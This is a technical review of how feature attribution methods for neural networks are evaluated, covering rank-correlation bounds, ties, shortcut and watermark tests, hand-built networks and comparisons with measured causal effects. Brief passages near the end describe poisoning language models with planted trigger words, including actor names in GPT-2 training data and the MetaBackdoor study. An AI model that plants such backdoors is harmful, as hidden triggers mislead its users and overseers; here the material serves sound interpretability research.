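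*AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), a paper on detecting poultry disease from sound, warns that constant background noise can make methods agree closely and so be mistaken for a robust explanation. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) measured whether methods fail on the same images. When the classes were hard to tell apart, the precision of GradCAM and that of its variant GradCAM++ had a correlation near 1 across images. When the classes were easy to tell apart, the highest correlation between any two methods was 0.54. Some methods also agree with each other but poorly predict causal effects that were measured directly, as described later.

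A high correlation is much more useful if someone has already validated one of the methods. Suppose gradients were known to have a tau of 0.9 with the true order. If attention had a tau of 0.4 with gradients, its tau with the true order would have to lie between 0.3 and 0.5. Jain and Wallace's argument against attention would then have been conclusive, but they had no validated method to compare attention with.

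The same reasoning applies when repeated runs of one method give different results. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reran SHAP on the same models and inputs, changing only the random sample of 100 background rows that supplies values for absent features. For a transformer trained on a credit dataset, two runs ranked different features first in 42.9 percent of comparisons. If only one feature can correctly be ranked first, at least one of the two runs was wrong whenever they differed, so the average run is wrong for at least 21 percent of predictions.

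Replacing the random rows with a fixed number of cluster centres made the results much more similar across runs. But for a decision tree on the same dataset, the top three features differed markedly from those for the full background data in 89 percent of cases with cluster centres, compared with 6 percent with random rows. Hwang and colleagues point out that the cluster centres change the quantity being estimated, so the stable scores may be correct for a different quantity.

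### Two questions, two true rankings

*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) argues that a trained model can have only one importance ranking for a decision, so disagreement between methods proves that at least one is unfaithful. This follows only if the methods are meant to recover the same ranking. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines scores as faithful if they predict the effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance, and if training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. Under this definition, different interventions can have different true rankings. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) adds that existing faithfulness measures can rank the same two explanations differently.

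If A and B aim at different true rankings, the first bound no longer applies. Let s be the tau between the two true rankings, and let a and b measure how well each method matches its own. Repeated use of the triangle inequality gives

a + b ≤ 2 − |t − s|

When s = 1, this reduces to the first bound. Both methods can be perfect only if t equals s. So if the correct answers to the questions the two methods address also correlate at 0.11, a tau of 0.11 between the methods is no evidence against either.

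The first bound holds for any ranking a user takes as the truth, so it still applies when the user has one particular question. If the user wants to know the effect of deleting single words, a tau of 0.11 between two methods' rankings shows that at least one of the methods is a poor guide to that effect, whatever its designers intended.

### Signs and ties

A ranking by signed score concerns which words push the prediction towards "positive", while a ranking by absolute value concerns which words matter most in either direction. The choice can therefore change both t and the true ranking that the methods should match. On the nap review, SHAP and LIME had a tau of −1 when words were ranked by signed score. One method's tau with the truth must then be exactly the negative of the other's, so if one is better than chance, the other is worse. When words were ranked by absolute value, the same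 scores had a tau of 0.2, and both methods could reach a tau of 0.6 with the truth.

The simple bounds assume there are no ties, but deleting an unimportant word often changes nothing, so many words are tied at zero. Ties can make the bounds fail. Suppose the two occurrences of "great" are equally important and "movie" is less important. Method A ranks the first "great" highest, method B ranks the second highest, and both rank "movie" last. They agree on two of three pairs, so t is 1/3 and the first bound would limit a + b to 1.33. But each method has a tau-b of 2/√6, or 0.82, with the truth, for a total of 1.63. The total exceeds the bound because the methods disagree only about the order of the two occurrences of "great", which are tied in the true ranking.

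Cicirello describes a remedy from earlier work that restores the triangle inequality by counting a pair tied in only one ranking as at least half a disagreement. With a penalty of one half, each method in the example has a corrected tau of 2/3, and the sum is 1.33. *MCIR* (2026), which introduces an attribution method that allows for dependent features, measures ranking disagreement as (1 − τ_b)/2. This is a reasonable way to compare two rankings, but the example shows that it can violate the bounds when there are ties.

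Rounding scores, or setting small ones to zero, creates more ties and can change the correlation. *Ties Matter* (2023), a study of evaluating machine translation metrics, sorted one metric's scores into equal-width buckets and found that its correlation could rise substantially. But bucketing left the correlation undefined for more groups of translations, so the correlations before and after were computed on different data.

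### Unimportant words and the choice of top words

Jukić and colleagues illustrate the effect of unimportant words on tau with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." One method gives the first six words scores rising from 0.01 to 0.06, and "great" gets 1.00. Another gives the first six words scores falling from 0.06 to 0.01, and "great" gets 0.80. Both methods would lead a user to "great", but their tau is negative. All 15 pairs among the first six words are discordant and the six pairs that include "great" are concordant, so tau is (6 − 15)/21 = −0.43. By the first bound, whatever the true order is, at least one method has a tau of at most 0.29 with it.

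Pearson's correlation compares the scores instead of their ranks, and here it is 0.99. Jukić and colleagues recommend it for this reason, and found it consistently higher than tau on real models. Between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on a BiLSTM, Pearson's correlation was 0.54 and tau was 0.35 on short film reviews, while on long ones they were 0.60 and 0.28.

Some of this gap arises because the two coefficients use different scales. For normally distributed scores, τ = (2/π) arcsin r, so a Pearson correlation of 0.54 corresponds to a tau of 0.36, almost exactly what they measured. A Pearson correlation of 0.60 corresponds to a tau of 0.41, so unimportant words may well explain part of the gap on long reviews. But Pearson's correlation can be as uninformative as tau. In the Rashomon example, it would stay near 1 however the other six words were ordered.

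The tau of 0.35 is far below the 0.87 that Neely and colleagues reported for the same two methods on the same dataset and type of BiLSTM. The studies differed in their word embeddings, number of test examples and other details. A correlation measured on one trained network may therefore be a poor guide to the correlation on another.

Comparing only the top k words leaves out the low-ranked words but requires a choice of k. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) studies this choice with six methods and a DistilBERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. To measure agreement, it takes every word that at least one method puts in its top k, calculates the share of methods that chose each word, and averages these shares. With two methods, the average can't fall below 0.5, because each word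 was chosen by at least one of them.

A larger k also raises the agreement expected by chance. The texts averaged 21 tokens. Two random selections of 4 tokens out of 21 share 19 percent of their tokens on average, and two random selections of 11 share 52 percent.

Kamp and colleagues therefore let k vary with the method and the text. They count a word as important if its score is higher than both its neighbours' scores and above the average for the text. This rule selected 4.5 words on average for a version of SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients, while annotators marked about 4. Integrated Gradients and input times gradient agreed better with the other methods than they did with a small fixed k, but their summed agreement scores were only 0.01 and 0.02 higher than with a fixed k of 4, and no higher than with a fixed k above 5. Since Integrated Gradients now highlighted more words, chance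 may explain some of this small improvement.

The rule can also omit an important word. If "not" scores 0.5 and "good" scores 0.6 in the phrase "not good", only "good" is a peak. Kamp and colleagues treat such neighbours as part of the same signal. That makes sense for a display, but omitting "not" is a loss for someone who wants to know what deleting it would do.

A similar bound applies to sets of top words. The Jaccard similarity of two sets is the number of members they share divided by the number of distinct members across both. One minus this similarity also obeys the triangle inequality, so if two methods' sets of top words have a similarity of 0.2, at least one of those sets has a similarity of at most 0.6 with the true set.

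### Agreement that appears in the total

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) uses DeepLIFT to explain a network that detects arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings with many channels, such as breathing, pulse and muscle activity. The paper checks DeepLIFT against GradientSHAP on one randomly chosen arousal, using the same baselines for both.

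Within each channel, they correlated the two methods' scores over time. The correlation was weak for most channels, and the strongest, for abdominal breathing, was only moderate. They then added up each channel's positive scores separately for each method and ranked the channels by their totals. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.93.

Both results can be true because summing a channel's scores over time discards their timing. Suppose one method scores breathing (3, 0) and pulse (1, 0) over two seconds, while another scores them (0, 3) and (0, 1). The methods disagree about when each channel mattered, but both give breathing a total of 3 and pulse a total of 1. Counting only positive scores also removes any disagreement about negative ones.

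Kraft and colleagues take the 0.93 as support for using DeepLIFT. It suggests that GradientSHAP would have produced a similar list of channels. But both methods compare the signal with the same random noise, and Kraft and colleagues warn that this baseline may cause artefacts in some channels. A channel could rank high with both methods because its signal differs greatly from the noise. Sleep specialists who inspect a single arousal also depend on the timing of the attributions, on which the methods agreed much less. Pulse, which DeepLIFT ranked second over the whole dataset, had the lowest agreement for the arousal examined, though one event can't show how common such cases are.

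Pooling results from different settings can produce a correlation that exists in none of them. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compared two measures of explanation quality and found a Spearman correlation of −0.237 across all its results, with a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰. Within the separate settings, the correlation was 0.035 and indistinguishable from zero. The same could happen in a study that compares two attribution methods by pooling words from long and short texts. If both methods give higher scores to words in short texts, the pooled scores will correlate even when the methods' rankings within each text are unrelated.

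### Training models so that explanations agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, changed the model instead of the methods. They trained small neural networks on three tabular datasets with a loss that combines two goals:

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement between the gradient and Integrated Gradients

The disagreement term falls as the Spearman and Pearson correlations between the two methods' scores rise. With λ at 0.5, the methods agreed more on new data. On a dataset of California house prices, their pairwise rank agreement (Krishna and colleagues' measure of the share of feature pairs that two methods put in the same order) rose from 87 to 96 percent. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which the loss did not include, it rose from 56 to 79 percent. Accuracy on the three datasets fell by between 0.1 and 1.7 percentage points.

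Without ties, this share equals (1 + t)/2, which is also the highest tau with the truth that both methods can reach at the same time. The training therefore raised this maximum for SmoothGrad and LIME from 0.56 to 0.79, but it has not been shown that the methods moved closer to it.

Schwarzschild and colleagues write that they can't easily evaluate the quality of the scores without ground truth. Instead, they doubled the number of features by adding random ones and counted how often a random feature ranked in a method's top five. The table gives these percentages for ordinary training and for training with the disagreement term.

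| Method | Bank marketing | House prices | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 30.4 → 25.1 | 22.6 → 21.2 | 11.8 → 9.1 |
| SHAP | 17.1 → 12.0 | 8.7 → 20.4 | 16.0 → 9.5 |
| Gradient | 1.1 → 0.1 | 0.0 → 1.4 | 4.0 → 1.7 |
| Input times gradient | 43.2 → 34.9 | 24.8 → 25.9 | 15.8 → 8.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 1.4 | 0.9 → 0.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 43.1 → 0.1 | 0.3 → 0.9 | 6.8 → 3.1 |

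Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that the training did not corrupt the explanations. The figures improved in 12 of the 18 cases, but on the house prices they got worse for five of the six methods, and the percentage for SHAP more than doubled. The test also covers only features that a good model should ignore, so it can't show whether the order of the useful features became more accurate.

The networks became more linear, which could make several methods more faithful, since most baseline methods give the same scores for a linear model. Yet when Schwarzschild and colleagues made networks similarly linear by penalizing large weights, agreement hardly improved. The gradient ignores a feature's distance from the baseline, so it can rank features differently from Integrated Gradients even in a linear model. The two rankings could agree if the network relied so heavily on a few features that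 the distances no longer affected the order. This would raise agreement without making either method more accurate, though nobody has shown that it happened.

Jukić and colleagues also increased agreement through training. One of their techniques, tying, keeps the network's internal vector for each word close to the word's original embedding. On short film reviews, it raised the mean tau between methods from 0.50 to 0.68 for the BiLSTM and from 0.15 to 0.33 for DistilBERT, with almost no loss of performance. Earlier work had developed tying to make attention more faithful, which gives some reason to hope that it makes other methods more faithful too. Jukić and colleagues acknowledge that judging methods by agreement assumes most of them are close to the truth, which they can't verify.

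The networks of Schwarzschild and colleagues originally had only six or seven input features, few enough to change each one in turn and record the effect on the output. Comparing the attribution scores with those effects, before and after training for agreement, would show whether the training also made the scores more faithful to that intervention.

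## Tests in which the right answer was planted

Researchers can test an attribution method by arranging beforehand which features a model will use. Some alter the training data so that no model can do well without the planted feature, and others set a network's weights by hand. The method passes if it gives high scores to the planted features and low scores to the rest. Planting avoids part of the difficulty of changing features one at a time, which requires deciding what to put in their place. It can also show that an attribution map is wrong about the model, whereas randomizing the network's weights can only show whether the map depends on the model. Sarpong and Commey add that planting gives researchers a controlled ground truth for what the model relies on, which human annotations can't supply.

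### Making sure that the model uses the planted feature

A trained model may not use a feature planted in its training data. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images, each with one shape in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly. When they showed it the shapes separately, it classified the edge shapes correctly but the central ones no better than chance. A test that treated both shapes as the right answer would have penalized a method for correctly assigning no importance to the central one.

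Correlated features cause the same problem. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset whose labels depend on features A and B, while C and D closely follow A and B. A model can rely on C and D instead and still be very accurate. An attribution that ranks C and D highest would then be faithful to the model but scored as wrong, because the answer key lists A and B.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a flaw in an earlier test that used pictures of dogs and birds. The background perfectly predicted the animal, so the test's designers expected a correct map to highlight only the background. But a model trained on these pictures was also accurate when shown only the animal.

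They solve this by first keeping each image's label with probability r and flipping it otherwise. A model that uses only the original image then has an expected accuracy no higher than the larger of r and 1 − r, so with r = 0.5 it can do no better than chance. They then add a mark, such as a watermark, to every image whose new label is positive. A model that classifies 95 percent of 200 test images correctly must be using the mark, because the probability of doing so well by guessing is below 10⁻⁴³.

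The model may also use the absence of a mark. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, the model can answer "negative" because the top edge is empty. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attribution as correct anywhere a mark could have appeared.

High accuracy proves that the model uses the mark, but other features may still affect the output. Suppose a model's score is 10m − 5 + b, where m is 1 if the mark is present and 0 if absent, and b lies between −4 and 4 depending on the bird in the picture. The score is positive exactly when the mark is present, so the model is always right. Yet changing the bird can shift the score by up to 8, compared with 10 for adding or removing the mark. A faithful attribution would therefore give the bird some credit.

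### Marks in photographs of birds

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 image classifiers to separate pairs of similar bird species, each with r = 0.5 and one of five marks: a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, a change in brightness, or a change in hue. About 70 of the classifiers exceeded 95 percent accuracy. For those classifiers, the researchers measured the share of the total absolute score that fell in the marked region, which should have been close to 100 percent. If the scores were random, this share would roughly equal the fraction of the image that the region covers.

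None of the five methods tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, GradCAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close to 100 percent. SHAP did best, averaging 69 percent for regions that covered 40 percent of the image, but its success depended on the type of mark. The methods were also often better at detecting a watermark's presence than its absence. LIME, for example, hides parts of an image, which can remove a watermark but can't add a missing one.

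Zhou and colleagues also computed scores at several stages of training. A network could only become more accurate by relying more on the mark, so the mark's share of the score should have risen with accuracy. It rose consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. SHAP also found large watermarks more easily than small ones, although users most need help finding the marks they would overlook.

Measuring the mark's share of the total score penalizes noisy maps heavily, even when they rank the mark first. Suppose the mark covers one pixel of a 100-pixel image and scores 10, while every other pixel scores 1. The mark's share is then only 10/109, or about 9 percent. These results are therefore stronger evidence against reading scores as proportions than against using them to find the most important pixels.

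### Planted words in text classifiers

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, used a measure that considers only the top of the ranking. They invented tokens that occurred nowhere in the original data, such as #0 and #1, and inserted them into copies of film reviews and online comments. The tokens determined the label of each copy in one of three ways:

- single token: #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1
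- token in context: #0 and #1 determine the label only if another special token is also present
- ordered pair: both tokens are present, and the one that comes first gives the label

A BiLSTM and a BERT model trained on a mixture of original and altered texts were at least 99.7 percent accurate on new texts with a shortcut, while models trained only on the original data scored 50 percent. This confirms that the shortcut was both necessary and sufficient for high accuracy on these texts.

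Precision is the share of a shortcut's k tokens that a method ranks in its top k. The table gives precision on short film reviews (SST-2). For the gradient, "length" and "mean" are two ways of combining a word's derivatives into one score.

| Method | BiLSTM, single token | BiLSTM, token in context | BiLSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
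| Gradient, length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Input times gradient | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Random ranking | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 | not given | not given | not given |

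The best method for one model can be among the worst for the other. On BERT, gradient length, a form of saliency, found nearly all the planted tokens. On the BiLSTM, input times gradient did better for all three shortcuts, but its precision on BERT was as low as 0.29.

These results also undermine agreement between methods as a test of faithfulness. On BERT, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline had the same precision, to two decimals, for every shortcut and dataset. Anyone who used these two to check the gradient would have rejected it for disagreeing with them, although it was the only one of the three that found the planted tokens.

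On the BiLSTM, the gradient's precision of about 0.5 for ordered pairs suggests that it usually found only one of the two tokens. To cover both, a user had to read down to the 15th word on average, compared with the 17th for a random ranking. But missing one token isn't necessarily an error, because every text in the shortcut test contained both, and a model that responded only to the first could also have reached 100 percent accuracy. Bastings and colleagues discouraged this by adding training texts with just one of the tokens and an unchanged label, but their accuracy checks can't rule it out. Deleting each token in turn and recording the output would show whether the model responded to both.

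Small choices in the calculation had large effects. If a word's derivatives in two embedding dimensions are 0.5 and −0.5, their mean is 0 while the length of the vector is 0.71, so the mean can hide a word that the output is very sensitive to. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had used the mean and found single planted tokens in only 12 to 13 percent of cases, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to the use of the mean.

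The baseline mattered just as much for Integrated Gradients on BERT. For single tokens in long film reviews, precision was 0.99 with the mask token as the baseline and 0.28 with the padding token. Neely and colleagues used padding tokens as the baseline, which may explain part of the low agreement they found on DistilBERT.

Bastings and colleagues did not test DeepLIFT or DeepSHAP. The results for Integrated Gradients can't be used in their place, since Integrated Gradients barely agreed with DeepLIFT on DistilBERT.

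Zhou and colleagues also tested attention by giving beer reviews random labels, then changing every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A BiLSTM learned to classify the reviews with over 97 percent accuracy. Articles made up 7.9 percent of the words but received only 10.3 percent of the attention, averaged over 11 training runs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that attention can hardly serve as an attribution. The attention might still have been on positions where the BiLSTM carried information about a nearby article, but a user who reads the weights as a heat-map over words would be misled either way.

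### Regions that cannot affect the output

Researchers can also make part of the input irrelevant, rather than making a feature necessary. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid and processed each one separately, with its own classifier at the end, so the class score for the top left photograph could not depend on the other three. They measured the share of positive attribution that fell on the correct photograph. A map that spread attribution evenly over the grid would score 1/4.

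The gradient, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients were almost perfect on two standard networks, VGG11 and ResNet18. This is limited evidence for these methods, because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is always zero. Guided Backprop also passed, though its maps barely change when a network's last layer is randomized.

The test did expose a fault in GradCAM, which highlighted both the top-left and bottom-right photographs. They showed the same class, but only one could have affected the score. GradCAM averages gradients over the whole image, so it can't distinguish between them.

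When the same networks processed the whole grid, the gradient-based maps of the input pixels were much worse, with positive scores almost as likely to fall outside the correct photograph as inside it. But in this version the other photographs can affect the class score. If two photographs in the grid show different breeds of dog, features of one may raise the class score of the other, and a faithful map should mark both. Disconnecting the photographs removes this ambiguity, but Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be used to check whether the scores within the correct photograph are right.

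### Networks with weights set by hand

Setting the weights by hand can provide an answer for every pixel. Zhang and colleagues built a network that counts the pixels of several colours in an image and names the most common one. Its basic component checks whether a whole number x is greater than i:

above(x, i) = relu(relu(x − i) − relu(x − i − 1))

The function above(x, i) gives 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. To detect the number 127, the network calculates relu(above(x, 126) − above(x, 127)). For x = 127 the result is 1 − 0 = 1, and for x = 128 it is 1 − 1 = 0. Three such detectors, one for each colour channel, recognize an exact colour. Every pixel of the target colour raises that colour's probability by the same rule, every pixel of a competing colour lowers it, and background pixels have no effect.

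Zhang and colleagues compared the maps with this known answer using an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the total absolute score that falls on relevant pixels. Recall is the average score of the relevant pixels after rescaling the map to a maximum of 1. A method failed if its F1 score was below 0.5.

DeepSHAP passed when the signs of its scores were ignored. It failed when only its positive scores were compared with the pixels that raise the probability, and when only its negative scores were compared with the pixels that lower it. It found the right pixels but often got the direction of their effect wrong. On photographs, it also gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. For a model like this one, ranking features by DeepSHAP's signed scores would be much less reliable than ranking them by absolute value.

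Even the pass is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the image was relevant. An uninformative map that gives every pixel the same score has a recall of 1 and a precision of s, the share of the image that is relevant. Its F1 score is 2s/(1 + s), so it would also pass, with a score above 0.5, on images where the coloured patches cover more than a third of the area.

Integrated Gradients passed with the true background colour as the baseline and failed with black, which was only slightly darker. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method needs a correct baseline. But part of its success is automatic, because background pixels that match the baseline would score zero even if the network responded to them.

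Zhang and colleagues also used the known answer to check deletion and insertion tests. They ranked attribution methods by each test and by the F1 score for positive pixels. Spearman's rho between the test and F1 rankings was 0.61 for deletion and 0.42 for insertion. They then added components that make the network behave unpredictably when given unfamiliar colours, as trained networks often do, and the correlations fell to 0.47 and 0.02. Altering the inputs did change the output, but the change no longer showed which pixels the network counts in ordinary images.

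### Logic gates

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, trained small convolutional networks and transformers on logical rules made of AND, OR and XOR (true when exactly one input is true). Some inputs had no effect on the correct answer. For networks that classified every test case correctly, they counted how often an attribution method scored an input needed for the answer below the highest-scoring irrelevant one.

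Integrated Gradients had the lowest failure rate of the 14 methods, at 26 percent. DeepLIFT failed in 32 percent of cases, Kernel SHAP in 45 percent and attention in 48 percent. The failure rate expected by chance depends on the number of inputs. With two needed and two irrelevant inputs, a random ranking fails in 83 percent of cases, because it puts both needed inputs on top only one time in six. No method captured all the needed information, even though Schwenke and Atzmueller handled negative scores in the way that suited each method best.

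All methods struggled with XOR. The earlier function h = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is XOR written as a formula. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value gave both of its inputs a score of zero at (1, 1), so an irrelevant input with any positive score would outrank them. This kind of failure comes from what these methods measure, so calculating the scores exactly would not prevent it.

Other failures may not be errors in the methods. Schwenke and Atzmueller note that changing an irrelevant input will probably still shift the network's numerical output slightly, without changing the predicted class. They expect a good method to give such inputs low scores anyway. But if an input affects the output, a faithful attribution of that output should reflect the effect, and only measuring the shift can show whether the score is too high.

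### An answer key that favours gradients

Logistic regression seems to make hand-set networks unnecessary, because anyone can read its coefficients. Agarwal and colleagues used these coefficients as the correct answer and measured the Spearman correlation between them and each method's scores.

| Method | Credit data (HELOC) | Income data (Adult) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 1.00 |
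| SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LIME | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| SHAP | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Input times gradient | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Random scores | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The gradient always ranks the features in the same order as the model's coefficients. If the model's probability is p, its derivative with respect to feature i is p(1 − p)wᵢ, where wᵢ is that feature's coefficient, and the factor p(1 − p) is the same for all features.

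For a linear model, SHAP's score for a feature is wᵢ times the feature's difference from the baseline, so its low correlation with wᵢ shows only that it measures something different. If the test had used these products as the right answer, SHAP would have done better than the gradient. Integrated Gradients should also multiply by the difference from the baseline, so its perfect result suggests that the software left out this factor.

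Agarwal and colleagues also added a little random noise to the features each method ranked highest and recorded how much the prediction changed. On the credit data, the average change was 0.076 for the gradient, 0.045 for SHAP and 0.039 for random rankings. The effect of equal noise on a feature is proportional to its coefficient, so the same ranking scores best on both tests, and the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

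### Subtler shortcuts in language models

A token such as #0 that perfectly predicts the label is probably much easier for attribution methods to find than the features that models normally use. The results of Bastings and colleagues suggest this. For the BiLSTM on long film reviews, the precision of input times gradient fell from 1.00 when the planted shortcut was a single token to 0.35 when it was a token in context. The evidence that makes a real review positive is usually spread over more words than either shortcut.

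In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a weaker clue in film reviews. They made one actor a sign of a positive review and another a sign of a negative one by inserting the actors' names into about 0.3 percent of the training reviews. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify the reviews. Replacing the original actor's name with the "negative" actor's lowered the model's accuracy on positive reviews from 84 to 54 percent. Using the "positive" actor's name in negative reviews lowered accuracy on those from 70 to 33 percent. The name therefore had a strong causal effect, but the model still used the rest of the text.

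When a model relies only partly on the name, nobody knows in advance where the name should rank in a particular review. Eshuijs and colleagues instead put either the "negative" actor or a random name into 1,000 positive reviews and tested how well the attribution scores separated the two. LIME and their own method both did better than Integrated Gradients. Their method looks for parts of the attention mechanism that push the prediction towards a label, then traces that effect back to the words. They designed it after studying how the same kind of model processed the planted names, which gave it an advantage in this test.

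Attribution can also find planted words in newer language models. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), Integrated Gradients attributions concentrated on a planted trigger word. However, the paper treats attribution as only correlational and uses controlled interventions to establish causes.

Passing a planted test is therefore weak evidence that a method will find subtler features. Failing one is more serious, at least if the user's model and settings resemble those in the test. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining a real model, users train a similar one that has to use a known feature and check whether the chosen method finds it. This can reveal a bad baseline or a bad way of combining derivatives. To find out how well the scores track features that weren't planted, researchers have to measure those features' effects directly, for example with pairs of sentences that differ in only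 one respect.

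## Attribution rankings compared with measured causal effects

Researchers can test attribution scores directly by comparing them with the changes in output measured after altering each feature of the same input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, calls the Pearson or Spearman correlation between the scores and these measured effects intervention-effect agreement. It also defines effect-size error as the average gap between score and effect, which only makes sense if both are in the same units. If every score is ten times the measured effect, the agreement is perfect but the error is large.

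### Concepts behind hateful memes

Bandyopadhyay, Hasanuzzaman and Ekbal (2024), in *Seeing Through VisualBERT*, tried to explain why a model classifies a meme as offensive. VisualBERT is a transformer that processes text and images together. Scores for words and pixels leave a gap here, because a racist meme may contain no racist word and no racist object. Annotators therefore drew up a list of 18 concepts, such as "holocaust", "violence", "politics" and "funny", and the model received these as an additional input. Each concept i has a vector cᵢ of 768 numbers and a weight wᵢ. The model reads the weighted sum

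L = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₈c₁₈

along with the meme. Part of each weight is the same for all memes and part depends on the meme's text. The model trained on 7,840 memes from Facebook's Hateful Memes dataset and reached an F1 score of 0.70 on another 660.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues measured each concept's causal effect on a prediction by setting the concept's weight to zero, running the model again and recording the absolute change in the class probability. For each test meme, they ranked the 18 concepts by this effect and then ranked them with six attribution methods. They averaged Kendall's tau between each method's ranking and the causal one.

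They also measured simulatability, which is how well an observer or a simpler model can predict the model's output from an explanation. Their simulator was a support vector machine, a standard classifier, which received only the ranked concepts as input. Annotators marked the relevant concepts for offensive test memes, and the last column below gives the share of these concepts that appeared in each ranking's top five. The paper calls DeepSHAP "DeepLIFTSHAP".

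| Ranking | Tau with causal ranking | Simulator's F1 score | Recall of relevant concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.859 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.017 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.010 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Input times gradient | −0.001 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| DeepLIFT | −0.001 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| DeepSHAP | −0.003 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Causal effect | 1 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues conclude that simple methods like saliency capture causality better than complex ones like DeepLIFT. The small negative values, −0.001 and −0.003, indicate no correlation in either direction, although the paper reads them as a negative correlation. For 18 concepts and 660 memes, the mean tau of unrelated rankings would typically be within about 0.007 of zero.

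According to the study's appendix, the rank correlation "among" methods such as DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP is low. The published correlations don't show this, because they compare each method only with the causal ranking. Given those correlations, the bounds on rank correlation allow almost any tau between DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, from nearly −1 to nearly 1. The same bounds limit the tau for saliency and DeepLIFT to between about −0.14 and 0.14, so those two methods barely agreed.

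### Signed scores and unsigned effects

The causal ranking does not depend on whether a concept raises or lowers the probability. Saliency scores normally don't show this either, because Captum, the software library used in the study, returns their absolute values by default. The other five methods give signed scores, and all five have a tau near zero.

A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose each concept vector has two numbers instead of 768, and the model's output is the first number in L minus the second. The gradient of the output with respect to L is then (1, −1), and the gradient with respect to cᵢ is wᵢ times that. The invented weights and vectors below give these scores:

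| Concept | Weight | Vector | Saliency (length of gradient) | Input times gradient | Size of effect when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| violence | 0.4 | (2, 1) | 0.57 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| funny | 0.3 | (1, 2) | 0.42 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| politics | 0.2 | (0, 1) | 0.28 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| gore | 0.1 | (1, 0) | 0.14 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Input times gradient gives the exact effect of every concept, including its direction. But ranking the concepts by their signed scores gives the order violence, gore, politics, funny, which has a tau of 0 with the effect sizes. Ranking them by absolute value would give a tau of 1, the same as saliency. Because this model is linear, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the Shapley value with a zero baseline all give the same signed scores as input times gradient, and therefore the same tau of 0.

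More generally, a signed ranking ranks the concept with the larger effect higher only when that effect is positive. If positive and negative effects are equally common at every size, even a method that measures every effect perfectly will average a tau of zero in this comparison.

The example also shows why saliency had an advantage. If the weights are held fixed, the gradient for each concept is that concept's weight times a vector shared by all 18 concepts, so saliency ranks the concepts by the size of their weights. The intervention sets those weights to zero. The 0.859 may therefore reflect how this model combines its concepts more than how saliency performs in general. If the vector for "gore" were (10, 0), removing the concept would change the output by 1.0, the largest effect of the four, but saliency would still rank it last.

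Input times gradient, by contrast, should do well in this test. With fixed weights, its summed score for a concept is the standard first-order estimate of the effect of setting that concept's weight to zero. A tau of −0.001 would be surprising for the absolute values of these scores, unless the model is very nonlinear in L.

Still, the sign mismatch is only a possible explanation. The paper doesn't say whether it ranked signed or absolute scores, or how it combined the 768 values for each concept. The explanation also requires large effects to be positive about as often as negative, which isn't obvious because most of the 18 concepts name things expected to make a meme more offensive. Repeating the comparison with absolute scores would show how much the signs matter.

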